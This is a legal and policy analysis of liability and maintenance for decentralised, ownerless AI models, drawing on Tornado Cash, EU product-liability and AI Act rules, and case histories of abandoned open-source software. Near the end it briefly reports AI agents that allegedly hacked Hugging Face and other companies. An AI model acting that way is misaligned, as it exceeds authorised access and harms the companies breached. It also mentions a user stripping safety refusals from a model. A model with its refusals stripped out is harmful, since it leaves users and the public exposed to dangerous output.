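Prosecutors relied on Storm's conduct as well as his code. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, says in *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted* that he and his co-founders paid for the infrastructure, promoted the service and cashed out more than $12 million. It also says that Storm kept the service going after the FBI had publicly linked hundreds of millions of dollars passing through it to North Korean hackers. The developers had given up control of the pools in 2020, two years before the theft of that money. Developers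 who make one component immutable and keep running the business around it can therefore take little reassurance from the verdict, but it does not make publishing code a crime.

Storm asked for an acquittal, and his lawyers later cited *Cox*. In April 2026 prosecutors called that ruling "inapposite" and said that Storm had taken no meaningful steps to curb illegal use, according to The Block's *DOJ rejects Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm's latest bid to dismiss charges* (2026). It is unclear whether Failla has decided Storm's motion or whether a second jury will hear the two unresolved counts. Storm's fellow developer Alexey Pertsev appealed after a Dutch court convicted him of money laundering in 2024 and sentenced him to 64 months in prison.

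A developer can also commit a crime through recklessness, without wanting anyone to break the law. Just Security describes a Californian whom a jury convicted of murder after their dogs killed a neighbor. There had been about 30 earlier incidents, and the owner had been warned repeatedly. Prosecutors might make a similar argument against an uploader who kept promoting a model after dozens of reports of dangerous doses. But they have been cautious with technology companies. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors charged the distracted backup driver, not the company or its engineers.

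### When many people trained the model

Suppose the patient sues the miners because the wrong dose came from something the model learned in training. Covenant-72B's software merged the miners' changes after every round. To find out what one miner contributed to the error, an expert would have to repeat the training without that miner, but that would also alter everyone else's later changes. If five miners had trained the model on texts that taught it the same mistake, each could argue that the error would have happened without them.

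A contest like Teutonic-I's may leave better evidence, because every winner is a complete model. If the organizers kept every version, an expert could ask each one the patient's question and find the first that gave the wrong dose, which might point to a single miner.

California courts have sometimes relaxed the rules on causation. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove who had fired it, so the court required each hunter to show that he hadn't. Neither could, and both were liable for the whole injury. This rule, called alternative liability, applies only if every defendant was careless. Courts also normally expect the claimant to sue everyone who might have caused the injury. The patient would struggle to meet either condition with 70 or more miners, most of them unidentified and probably not careless.

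*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) introduced market-share liability. Judith Sindell said she had developed tumors because her mother had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriages. About 200 companies had made it from the same formula, and she couldn't tell which had made her mother's pills. The California Supreme Court let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share unless it proved it could not have made those pills.

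If 70 miners had equal shares, this rule would make each one pay about $14,286. If the patient found only three, those three would pay about $42,857 in total, or 4% of the loss. But three miners out of 70 are not a substantial share. A more basic problem is that DES pills were interchangeable and equally dangerous, whereas one miner's changes might have caused the error and another's might have reduced it. English courts relaxed the causation requirement for workers whom several employers had exposed to asbestos in *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), but they have kept that exception narrow.

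The patient can sue over the release without identifying which miner introduced the wrong dose, if the uploader would have found the error with a reasonable test.

The same approach could apply to the three identified voters. People who agree to do something careless together can each be liable for the result, as when two drivers race on a public street and one hits a pedestrian. If the DAO's members had read a report of wrong doses and voted for release anyway, each of the three could be liable even though no single vote decided the outcome. This claim, unlike one based on partnership, wouldn't depend on whether the DAO was a business. If the members had no reason to suspect a problem, the patient would have a much weaker case.

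### Would liability stop volunteers from publishing?

After the *Tulip* appeal, New Law Journal (2023) reported lawyers' fears that anyone who had ever contributed open-source code could owe duties to all its users. Developers might face billion-dollar claims from people they had never dealt with, which would be "a major deterrent to open-source coding". L0la L33tz's *"This Is Not How The First Amendment Works" Storm Defense Tells SDNY* raises a similar concern about prosecuting people who write free software, since a US court has treated code as a form of speech.

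The fear of ruinous claims is reasonable even if most of them would fail. A volunteer may have no insurance and no money for a lawyer. Liability could also encourage people to publish under pseudonyms, which would leave more victims with no one to sue.

But the lawyers' description of *Tulip* is broader than Birss's reasoning, which concerned people with the passwords to change the software. Negligence law also reaches fewer people than the objection implies, since someone who fixed a few lines of training code is unlikely to have breached any duty to the patient. The US Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 already shields many unpaid volunteers for nonprofits from claims of ordinary carelessness, although a miner who earned more than $500 a year in tokens would probably not qualify. European product and AI laws exempt some open-source software.

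The case for protecting the person who decides to release a model is weaker. Giving a model away does not make it safer, and if nobody else is liable, a patient harmed by its answers bears the loss. A volunteer who can't afford to test a model's medical answers can still warn people not to rely on them, or decide not to release the model.

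## What do product and AI laws say when no manufacturer can be found?

A patient who can't prove that anybody was careless may still have a product liability claim. In the European Union, product liability law also determines who pays when the manufacturer is abroad or unknown. The Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), extends these rules to software that reaches the market after December 8, 2026. AI statutes mostly impose safety duties and let authorities order recalls, and they rarely entitle a victim to money.

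### When an AI system is a product

Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on the user's machine or on a remote server. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. The manufacturer must pay compensation if the defect causes death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, but not if it causes only financial loss.

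The recitals in the pre-publication text of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Recitals guide judges but do not bind them. These recitals also exclude information, such as the contents of an e-book or "the mere source code of software", from product liability. A defendant could therefore argue that a wrong dose from an AI system is only wrong information.

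The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument under the previous directive. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat aching joints with grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it meant minutes. A reader suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court ruled that inaccurate health advice does not make a newspaper a defective product.

A dosing app is different because it works out an answer for a particular patient, and the recitals name AI systems as products. Someone who published only a model's weights has a better chance with the argument, because weights do nothing until another program runs them and the directive does not mention them.

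The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If a product's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the link, the claimant need only show that it is likely, and the court must then presume it unless the defendant proves otherwise. According to the recitals, a person suing over an AI system does not have to explain how it works. The patient could therefore win without discovering which miner's training text led to the wrong dose. The defendant can't rely on a disclaimer, because no contract can exclude this liability.

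### Who pays in the manufacturer's place

Article 8 of the directive lists the manufacturer first among those a victim can pursue. The term includes anyone who makes the product, has it made, or presents themselves as its maker by putting their name on it. A company that sells an anonymous model under its own brand is therefore the manufacturer, even if it doesn't know who trained the model. If a defective component caused the harm, the component's manufacturer can be liable as well. Article 8 then lists other people the victim can pursue.

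| Who | When they are liable | If the model's maker is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Whenever the product is defective | Includes a company that puts its own name on the model |
| Importer or authorized representative | If the manufacturer is outside the EU | A free download usually has neither |
| Fulfillment service provider, such as a warehouse that packs and ships goods | If the manufacturer is outside the EU and has no importer or representative there | Hardly relevant to software |
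| Distributor | If the victim can identify nobody above in the EU, and the distributor fails to name anyone within a month | A business that sells the model or access to it |
| Online marketplace | As for a distributor, but only if consumers would think that it was the seller or controlled the seller | Seldom a site that hosts free models |

If an online shop in Vilnius sells a medical chatbot released under a pseudonym and the chatbot injures a customer, the customer can ask the shop who made it. The shop then has one month to name a manufacturer, importer or representative in the EU, or the business that supplied it with the chatbot. If it fails, it owes the customer the same compensation as a manufacturer would. The directive does not specify how much detail the shop must give, but a username that can't be traced to anyone would defeat the rule's purpose.

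Someone who substantially modifies a product and then puts it on the market also becomes its manufacturer. Where no product safety law sets a different threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original maker did not foresee, and creates or increases a danger. Audnai, the anonymous Hugging Face user, removed the safety refusals from Z.ai's model. That change could meet this test if Audnai was acting commercially.

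The time limits also help people who don't know whom to sue. The victim has three years to start a case, but that period begins only when the victim knows, or should know, the identity of someone liable. The absolute limit is normally ten years from the product's release, or 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear.

### Free software and the companies that build on it

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The recitals add that uploading such software to an open repository is not commercial in itself. Supplying it for a price is commercial. So is supplying it in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

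A network that answers medical questions for free but keeps them to train its next model may therefore be commercial. A network that gives its model away while its members hope their token will rise in price is harder to classify, as it is in partnership law. The directive does not mention tokens, so a court would have to decide whether the whole project is a business.

It is also unclear which open-weight models qualify as open-source software. The recitals describe such software as having source code that is openly shared and that anyone may freely use, modify and redistribute. The Apache License grants these freedoms for Covenant-72B's weights. A court might hesitate to treat a model as open-source if its makers published the weights but kept the training code or data secret.

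The exemption protects the person who gave the software away, but according to the recitals, a victim can still hold a company liable for a defect in the software if the company built it into a commercial product. The company cannot recover the loss from the original maker under the directive. A separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, gives limited cybersecurity duties to some organizations that support open-source projects.

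Dividing liability this way is reasonable, since the company chose the model, earns money from it and can buy insurance. It also gives the company a reason to test a model before using it. But when people use a free model directly, there is no such company to hold liable.

Article 8(5) lets member states use an existing compensation scheme or set up a new one, but does not require it, when a victim gets no compensation because nobody is liable or because those who are liable are insolvent or no longer exist. The article may not cover a free model at all, because the directive excludes non-commercial open-source software. This matters little in practice, since the recitals leave states free to run insurance and social security schemes outside the directive.

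### Where the new rules apply

EU directives generally take effect through national laws, and member states must adopt theirs for the Product Liability Directive by December 9, 2026. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve states had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no publicly known progress. More states have probably adopted laws since then.

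A patient in a state that misses the deadline can't simply rely on the directive against a private company. National judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but older product laws may not cover software. The patient could in some circumstances sue the state for failing to adopt the directive, a possibility the Court of Justice recognized in *Francovich* (1991).

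The old rules also still govern products that reached the market before December 2026. Covenant-72B and Teutonic-I appeared before then, so the new rules would not cover those releases even if their makers had acted commercially. But a company that launches an app built on either model in 2027 is putting a new product on the market.

Victims who fall outside the directive can still bring negligence claims under national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help them. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

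*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability legislation in October 2026. The center-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provided a full rulebook. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the gaps with another Socialist member, Brando Benifei, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to a system. Kokalari's reply does not address compensation for victims, because the AI Act does not create a right to it. But the withdrawn proposal would not have solved the problem of ownerless systems either, because a victim would still have needed a defendant before a court could presume fault.

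### Whether a DAO can be a provider

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, places most of its duties on the provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the act's definitions, a provider can be a human being, an organization with legal personality, or a "public authority, agency or other body". To count as one, it must develop an AI system or model, or have one developed, and put it on the market or into service under its own name.

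An unregistered DAO may not be a legal person, but it could be an "other body". But this phrase follows "public authority" and "agency", which suggests that it means other public bodies. EU data protection law uses the same phrase to define who is responsible for personal data. In a 2024 case about Belgium's official journal, the Court of Justice held that a body could have that responsibility without legal personality. That body was part of the state, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a DAO could qualify.

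Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models (those that can perform many different tasks), when several people or organizations develop a model together, the provider is usually whoever coordinates them, although it may be the group itself. This suggests that Covenant AI is the provider of Covenant-72B. For Teutonic-I, an authority would probably look first at the contest's organizers. The provider would be much harder to identify if a model's developers coordinated only through anonymous votes.

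By contrast, the Product Liability Directive defines a manufacturer only as a "natural or legal person". A victim would have to show that national law gives the DAO legal personality, or argue that its members are the manufacturers. An unregistered DAO could therefore have duties under the AI Act, but a victim might have to sue its members as individuals.

### When someone who changes a model becomes its provider

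The AI Act transfers the provider's duties to anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. High-risk systems include AI in medical devices that need certification by an outside body. A company that turns a general chatbot into a dosing app would probably become the provider of a high-risk system.

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For Covenant-72B, which took about 5 × 10²³ operations to train, the threshold would be about 1.7 × 10²³ operations.

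Removing a model's safety refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. Audnai would therefore probably not have become the provider of a general-purpose model, even though the modification made the model more dangerous. This is a weakness in the guidelines, because computation is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's risks. The Product Liability Directive's test fits such cases better because it is based directly on the danger.

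Under the same guidelines, if a model's developer has clearly excluded the EU from its market, a company that builds the model into a system and sells that system there takes on the duties of the model's provider.

### What open-source developers don't have to do

The AI Act does not cover AI systems released under a free and open-source license unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or fall under certain transparency rules. The last exception is broad because it includes chatbots, which must make clear to people that they are talking to a machine.

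Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties. Those who publish a model's weights, design and instructions under an open license do not have to prepare technical documents for regulators and app builders, but they must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the act treated Teutonic-I's organizers as providers, they would find this summary hard to write because the miners chose their own training text.

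The EU's AI Act normally requires model providers outside the EU to appoint an authorized representative there, but it exempts open-source providers. The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses a "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Training Covenant-72B took about a twentieth of that. A DAO outside the EU can therefore release an open-source model of this size without appointing a representative for European regulators to contact.

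However, the act makes it harder to use such a model in a high-risk product. The product's provider and the model's supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical help the provider will receive. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. Someone who builds a dosing app on an anonymous general-purpose model may have nobody to sign with. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the act, adds fines for breaking the rule on written agreements.

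The rule does not apply yet. The omnibus postponed most requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026. They now start on December 2, 2027 for uses that the act lists separately, such as recruitment, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design.

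### Who receives a recall order

Under the AI Act, a recall means getting a system back from the organizations that use it, taking it out of service or disabling it. A withdrawal stops further supply. If a national authority finds that a system is dangerous and breaks the rules, the authority orders the relevant "operator" to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. If the operator fails to act, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country.

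Under the act, operators include providers, importers, distributors, authorized representatives and deployers, which are people or bodies that use the system professionally. An authority that can't find a provider can therefore turn to a hospital that uses the system or a business that resells it. A system that carries only the name of an unregistered DAO might not have an importer, because the act defines an importer as someone who brings in a system bearing the name of a foreign natural or legal person. The business that brought it in could still be a distributor.

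People who use a system privately are not deployers, so an authority could not treat a hobbyist with a downloaded model as an operator on that basis. But EU market surveillance law gives authorities some powers that don't depend on identifying the system's maker. If an authority cannot remove a serious risk any other way, it can order a website to take down material about the product or display a warning. If the website ignores the order, the authority can require internet companies to restrict access to the site.

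The rules for general-purpose models depend much more on having a provider. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission exercises these powers through its AI Office. It can also request that a provider withdraw or recall a model, but the act does not specify who receives the request if there is no provider.

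*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, starting with companies. In December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission could soon investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other companies. These cases will test the new powers, but not against a group that has no office, turnover or representative.

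From December 2, 2026, the omnibus also bans AI systems intended to make fake nude images of identifiable people without their consent. It bans other systems that can readily produce such images if they lack reasonable safeguards. The ban would cover a service like ClothOff if it operated in the EU, and authorities could act without waiting for a victim to sue.

### American law

American AI statutes mostly regulate the largest companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, about 200 times as many as Covenant-72B took. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, has a similar focus and takes effect in January 2027. Neither statute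 would give the patient a right to compensation.

California's AB 316 covers anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Since January 2026, it has barred these defendants from using the defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law has no minimum size and no exception for open-weight models. It could stop an uploader from blaming the model, but it leaves other defenses intact, including that the harm was unforeseeable, and it does not help a claimant find the uploader.

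In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue their developers. It would also require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive court papers. This would help victims sue a foreign company that wants American customers, but an anonymous developer would have little reason to comply.

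Ordinary product liability law may do more. In California, businesses that sell a defective product can be strictly liable even if they did not make it. Angela Bolger bought a replacement laptop battery on Amazon from a seller using the invented name "E-Life". The battery exploded and burned her. The company behind the name never appeared in court, but in *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020) a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable because of its part in the sale, which included storing the battery, taking the payment and shipping the product.

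A business that sells access to an anonymous model resembles Amazon in some ways. It is harder to say whether the model's answers are a product. *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, the case about the mushroom encyclopedia, also rejected strict liability for ideas in a book, but the judges suggested that faulty software might be different. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies insofar as they concerned the app's design. A wrong dose could count as a design failure or as bad information, so the patient could not be sure of winning.

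### What hosts have to do

A host that stores a model may be easier to find than its maker. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for illegal content that a user uploads if the host doesn't know about the content and acts quickly once it finds out. Hosts must let people report illegal content. A sufficiently clear report counts as knowledge, unless the host would need a detailed legal examination to recognize the content as illegal. The host must normally explain a removal to the uploader if it has their contact details. It has no general duty to search its files for illegal material.

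Losing this protection does not automatically make a host liable, because the victim still needs a claim under another law. It may also be unclear whether a model is illegal. A host can fairly easily recognize a model advertised for making fake nude images of real people. A general model that sometimes gives a wrong drug dose is harder to judge, because most of its uses are lawful and the host may have no medical expertise.

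In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. A site that only stores model files has a good argument that this protects it from claims over what its users upload. *Bolger* suggests a limit, because the court held that section 230 did not protect Amazon from liability for its own role in selling the battery, though a host that only offers a free download has a much smaller role.

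In both the US and the EU, the protection is more doubtful for a company that runs an ownerless model and sends its answers to users than for a site that stores a copy. The uploader provided the weights, but the company's computers produced the harmful answer. At a US Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that section 230 might not cover content that AI generates, but a remark during argument doesn't settle the question. The EU's Digital Services Act raises a similar problem, because its protection for hosts covers information that users ask them to store.

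### The patient under the EU rules

Suppose the patient lives in Lithuania, and the DAO releases its model in 2027. In version A, the company behind the paid app is its manufacturer, because it developed the app and sold it under its own name. The company can't avoid liability by blaming the DAO, and the patient doesn't have to prove that the company was careless.

A dosing app would probably need certification as a medical device. If the company never got it, the court could presume the app was defective, provided the certification rules protect against this kind of injury. The company could then owe the whole $1,000,000. If the company were outside the EU, the patient could also claim against an importer or representative in the EU.

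If the company could pay only $300,000, the patient could try to collect the DAO's $200,000 through a negligence claim under national law. That would still leave $500,000 unpaid unless someone had insurance or Lithuania had a suitable compensation scheme.

In version B, which involves only the DAO and the volunteers, the directive probably would not apply if the DAO released the model under an open-source license, charged nothing and did not collect users' data in return. The patient would then have to prove that a particular person had been careless. If the model was not high-risk, the AI Act would impose few obligations on the DAO and would not require it to have a representative in the EU.

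If the network instead charged for answers and paid the volunteers in tokens, the patient could argue that the 40 voters had the model developed and were therefore its manufacturers. If a court agreed, the patient could demand the full $1,000,000 from any of the three identified voters without proving carelessness. But voting to release a model is not the same as having it developed, and some of the 40 may have played no part before the vote.

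The patient might also argue that a paid volunteer is a distributor. If so, a volunteer who could not name a manufacturer or supplier within a month would owe the whole loss, despite having run the model on only one computer. A court might avoid this harsh result by finding that the volunteer merely provided computing power to the network. The patient would first have to identify the volunteer.

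## What happens when the maintainer of widely used software disappears?

Compensating the patient would not correct the DAO's model, and if the DAO has dissolved, nobody may have a duty to correct it. Open-source programmers have dealt with this problem for decades. A maintainer decides which changes go into open-source software and publishes new versions. Many maintainers are volunteers whose licenses promise no further work, so they can stop at any time. Their users then depend on someone else for repairs, much as the users of an ownerless model would.

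### How often maintainers leave

Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, examined 1,932 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They estimated each project's "truck factor", the smallest number of developers who would have to leave, or be hit by a truck, to put the project in serious trouble. They identified each file's main authors from who had created it and who had changed it most, then found the smallest group that had written at least half of the files. In 57% of the projects, this group was one person.

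The researchers counted developers as gone if their last change came at least a year before the project's most recent one. By this measure, 315 projects (16%) had lost all their core developers at least once. Of these, 128 (41%) survived because someone else took over, usually one person and usually within a year. Thirty-three of these rescuers answered a survey, and about half said they had stepped in because they used the software themselves. Five said they had trouble getting access to the official code.

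These figures are rough. About 18% of core developers had stopped for more than a year and then returned, so some of the departures were only long breaks. But the researchers excluded projects already labeled as unmaintained, which makes abandonment look rarer than it is.

People who rely on abandoned software often do nothing about it. In *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*, Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues studied 28,100 packages from npm, a registry of JavaScript packages that programmers build into their own projects. Each had at least 10,000 downloads in some month between 2015 and 2020. The researchers counted a package as abandoned if its maintainer had announced this, or if at least two years of regular activity were followed by two years of none. They found that 4,108 packages, or 15%, were abandoned, and estimated that about 78,000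 active GitHub projects relied directly on one of them.

They then followed a sample of 2,288 of these projects until September 2023. Only 18% removed the abandoned package, after an average of 13.5 months. Projects did better with security patches that they had to install by hand, but only 44% installed them, after an average of 8.5 months. A fix can therefore exist for a long time without reaching the people who need it.

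Projects removed an abandoned package 1.58 times as fast when its maintainer had announced that maintenance was ending. If an anonymous group just stops posting, its users get no such warning.

Some abandoned packages need no attention. *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019) found that about 496,000 of npm's 801,000 packages had gone a year without a new version, but many are only a few lines long and may be finished. Heavily used packages often still have an attentive maintainer. *What About Our Bug?* examined 30,340 bug reports across 500 of the packages that others rely on most and found that the typical project responded to 70% of its reports.

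### Four projects that lost a maintainer

In March 2016 npm, the company that ran the JavaScript package registry, gave the name of one of Azer Koçulu's packages to the messaging company Kik. Koçulu withdrew more than 250 packages in protest. One was left-pad, eleven lines of code that add characters to the start of a piece of text. Thousands of projects relied on it, often without their developers' knowledge, and many stopped working. Its license let anyone copy it, so another programmer published a replacement within ten minutes. But some projects required the exact version that Koçulu had withdrawn, and only npm could restore that version.

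Dominic Tarr maintained a package called event-stream without pay and no longer used it. In September 2018 he handed it to a stranger who had offered by email to maintain it. The new maintainer added a component that soon contained code for stealing bitcoin. By the time users alerted Tarr, he no longer had permission to publish a correction.

Lasse Collin maintained xz, a data-compression program included in most versions of Linux, as an unpaid hobby. Several apparent users complained that he was too slow and pressed him to share the work. He eventually promoted a helpful contributor called Jia Tan to co-maintainer. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version containing a hidden way into some of the computers that ran it. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan is.

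Ingress NGINX ended in a more orderly way. It directs web traffic to programs that run on Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many servers. For years only one or two people maintained it, in their spare time. In November 2025 the Kubernetes project announced that maintenance would end in March 2026 because too few volunteers had come forward to help with it or build a successor. Existing installations would keep working but get no more security fixes.

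| Case | Who had authority | Who noticed the trouble | Who acted | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left-pad, 2016 | Koçulu over the package, npm over the registry | Developers whose software stopped working | A volunteer, then npm | About 2.5 hours |
| event-stream, 2018 | The new maintainer over the package, npm over the registry | A user who examined the new component | npm, which removed the harmful code | About seven weeks after the harmful code appeared |
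| xz, 2024 | Collin and Jia Tan over the project, each Linux distributor over its own copy | A Microsoft engineer investigating slow logins | Distributors, which returned to older versions, and later Collin | Five weeks until the warning, then about a day for the main distributors |
| Ingress NGINX, 2025–2026 | The Kubernetes project's committees | The maintainers themselves | The committees, which told users to switch | About four months' notice |

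npm and the Linux distributors could act within days of learning about the malicious code in event-stream and xz because they controlled where people got the software. The code took much longer to find because both projects' new maintainers were hiding what they had done.

Kubernetes belongs to a well-funded foundation, so Ingress NGINX had a legal entity behind it. The foundation's support made it possible to retire the project in an orderly way but did not bring in a new maintainer.

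### How someone else takes over

Debian, a version of Linux that volunteers assemble from tens of thousands of packages, has one of the most complete procedures for replacing a maintainer. A maintainer who wants to stop files a public report declaring the package orphaned and lists Debian's quality-assurance group as the package's new maintainer. Any Debian developer can then publish fixes on the group's behalf. A volunteer who wants to adopt the package retitles the report to announce the adoption, publishes a version that names them as maintainer, and closes the report. If nobody adopts the package and it becomes a burden, the group can ask the archive's managers to drop it from future versions of Debian.

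If a Debian maintainer disappears without giving up their packages, a separate team tries to contact them and can orphan the packages if they don't answer. A volunteer can also "salvage" a neglected package by announcing the plan, waiting 21 days for objections, and then submitting a new version to a queue that holds it for at least another seven days. The maintainer can stop the takeover by objecting. If a serious fault can't wait that long, another developer can publish a fix without taking over the package.

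Debian is not a legal entity. A New York nonprofit, Software in the Public Interest, holds money and trademarks for it. A group that is not a legal entity can therefore repair abandoned software, provided it controls the archive that people get their updates from.

PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, follows a policy called PEP 541. It treats a package as abandoned only if its administrators can't reach the owner, nobody has released a version for 12 months, and the owner has shown no activity on the project's home page. The administrators try to contact the owner at least three times and give up after six weeks. Anyone who wants to continue the package must show that they also tried to reach the owner, that they have improved their own copy, and that publishing it under another name would not be enough. The administrators can then transfer the name without the owner's consent. An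 owner who answers and refuses keeps the name, even after years without a release.

The Apache Software Foundation, a US nonprofit, retires projects to what it calls the Attic. The committee that manages a project normally votes to retire it and asks the foundation's board to dissolve the committee. If too few members remain to vote, the board can do this without them. Volunteers then lock the code against changes, close the mailing lists and put a notice on the website. Old versions stay available, but the Attic doesn't fix faults or publish new versions. Anyone can continue the work under another name, or ask the foundation to revive the project with a new committee.

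Some volunteer groups adopt abandoned packages, and *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges* (2024) recommends relying on these groups. To deliver fixes to existing users automatically, a group still needs access to the package's original name or archive.

Debian and PyPI ask a would-be successor for evidence of work. Bittensor instead requires anyone taking over an old subnet to lock up tokens, which proves that they have money but not that they can maintain the subnet.

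### The open-source steward in European law

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices. Its main duties fall on manufacturers, whether individuals or companies. Guidance from July 2026 confirms that free software is generally outside the act unless it is part of a commercial activity, according to Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source*.

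The act creates a category, the open-source software steward, for organizations that support important free software. A steward must be a legal person other than a manufacturer. It must provide sustained support for particular open-source products intended for commercial use, and play a main role in keeping them viable. The Apache Software Foundation probably qualifies.

A steward must have a written cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and helps developers deal with security faults. It must also cooperate with the authorities and, if it is involved in development, report faults that attackers are exploiting. It doesn't have to repair anything itself, and the authorities can't fine it for breaking these rules.

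Manufacturers have stricter duties, some of which began on September 11, 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a fault in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents, but the final report is due a month after the fuller notice. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, dates the stewards' own reporting duties from December 11, 2027, when most of the act takes effect.

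Manufacturers must report on older products too. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that this duty continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product, whereas the duty to deal with faults ends with the support period. From December 2027, a manufacturer that is closing down must also warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users, but the act doesn't require it to find a successor.

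An unregistered DAO is unlikely to qualify as a steward. If it earns money from its software, the authorities might treat its members as manufacturers, but if it gives the software away, it will probably have no obligations under the act. The same goes for a single volunteer like Collin, however many people depend on the work. Bittensor's foundation might qualify as a steward for the network's software, but it plans to dissolve.

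The act instead relies on companies that build free software into their own products. They must check the components they use and deal with security faults in the whole product for as long as they support it. If a component has no maintainer, the company has to repair or replace it. But the company has to protect only its own product, so people who use the abandoned component directly may never receive the fix.

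Anyone can voluntarily report a fault to a national cybersecurity team or ENISA without taking on new duties. The team must normally tell the manufacturer about a fault that attackers are exploiting, but this does little good if the software has no manufacturer.

The act wouldn't help the patient much. A wrong dose is not a cybersecurity fault unless someone tampered with the model, and products under the EU's medical device rules are exempt. The act also defines software in terms of computer code, so it is unclear whether a file of model weights counts as software.

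### Whether an abandoned model could find a new maintainer

A programmer could replace left-pad in minutes because its code showed exactly what it did. When a model gives a wrong dose, there is no line of code to correct. Researchers can sometimes find and edit a particular fact in a model's parameters, but the edit may change other answers too. The usual remedy is to collect correct examples, train the model further on them and test the result.

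A volunteer could give Covenant-72B extra training on 10 million tokens of corrected dosing advice for less than $10. At six operations per parameter per token, this takes about 4.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. A $50-an-hour server with eight Nvidia B200 processors, working at a plausible 7 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, would finish in about ten minutes. Repeating the model's whole training on the same server would take over two years, cost about $1 million, and require the original training text.

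Checking the correction would take much more work than making it. The volunteer would have to confirm that the model now gives the right dose however a patient words the question, and that its advice about other medicines hasn't become worse. If a pharmacist spent two minutes on each of 2,000 answers, the check would take about 67 hours. A volunteer who took over an abandoned model and released the corrected version without this check could be liable in negligence for the next wrong dose.

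Someone must also notice the fault. The engineer who discovered the problem in xz was investigating logins that took half a second too long. A model that gives a wrong dose keeps running normally, and a patient who has to ask for the right dose is unlikely to notice the error.

Fewer people may take over abandoned models than abandoned code, because models become outdated quickly. Teutonic-I, for example, outscored Covenant-72B within five months. A company that sells a dosing app may prefer to switch to a newer model, though it would have to repeat its medical tests. *Designing Abandabot*, which draws on interviews with 22 open-source maintainers, similarly found that the effect of abandonment depends partly on whether alternatives are available.

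Companies usually give notice before they retire a model, but nobody promises this for an ownerless one. According to *When the Model Retires* (2026), OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released ones.

Even a model from a known company can disappear from its usual address. In August 2024 Runway deleted its models from Hugging Face, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator. Software that fetched the model by name could no longer download it, much as had happened with left-pad. Users uploaded a copy under a new account unconnected with Runway. This restored access, but people can copy a model without understanding or correcting it.

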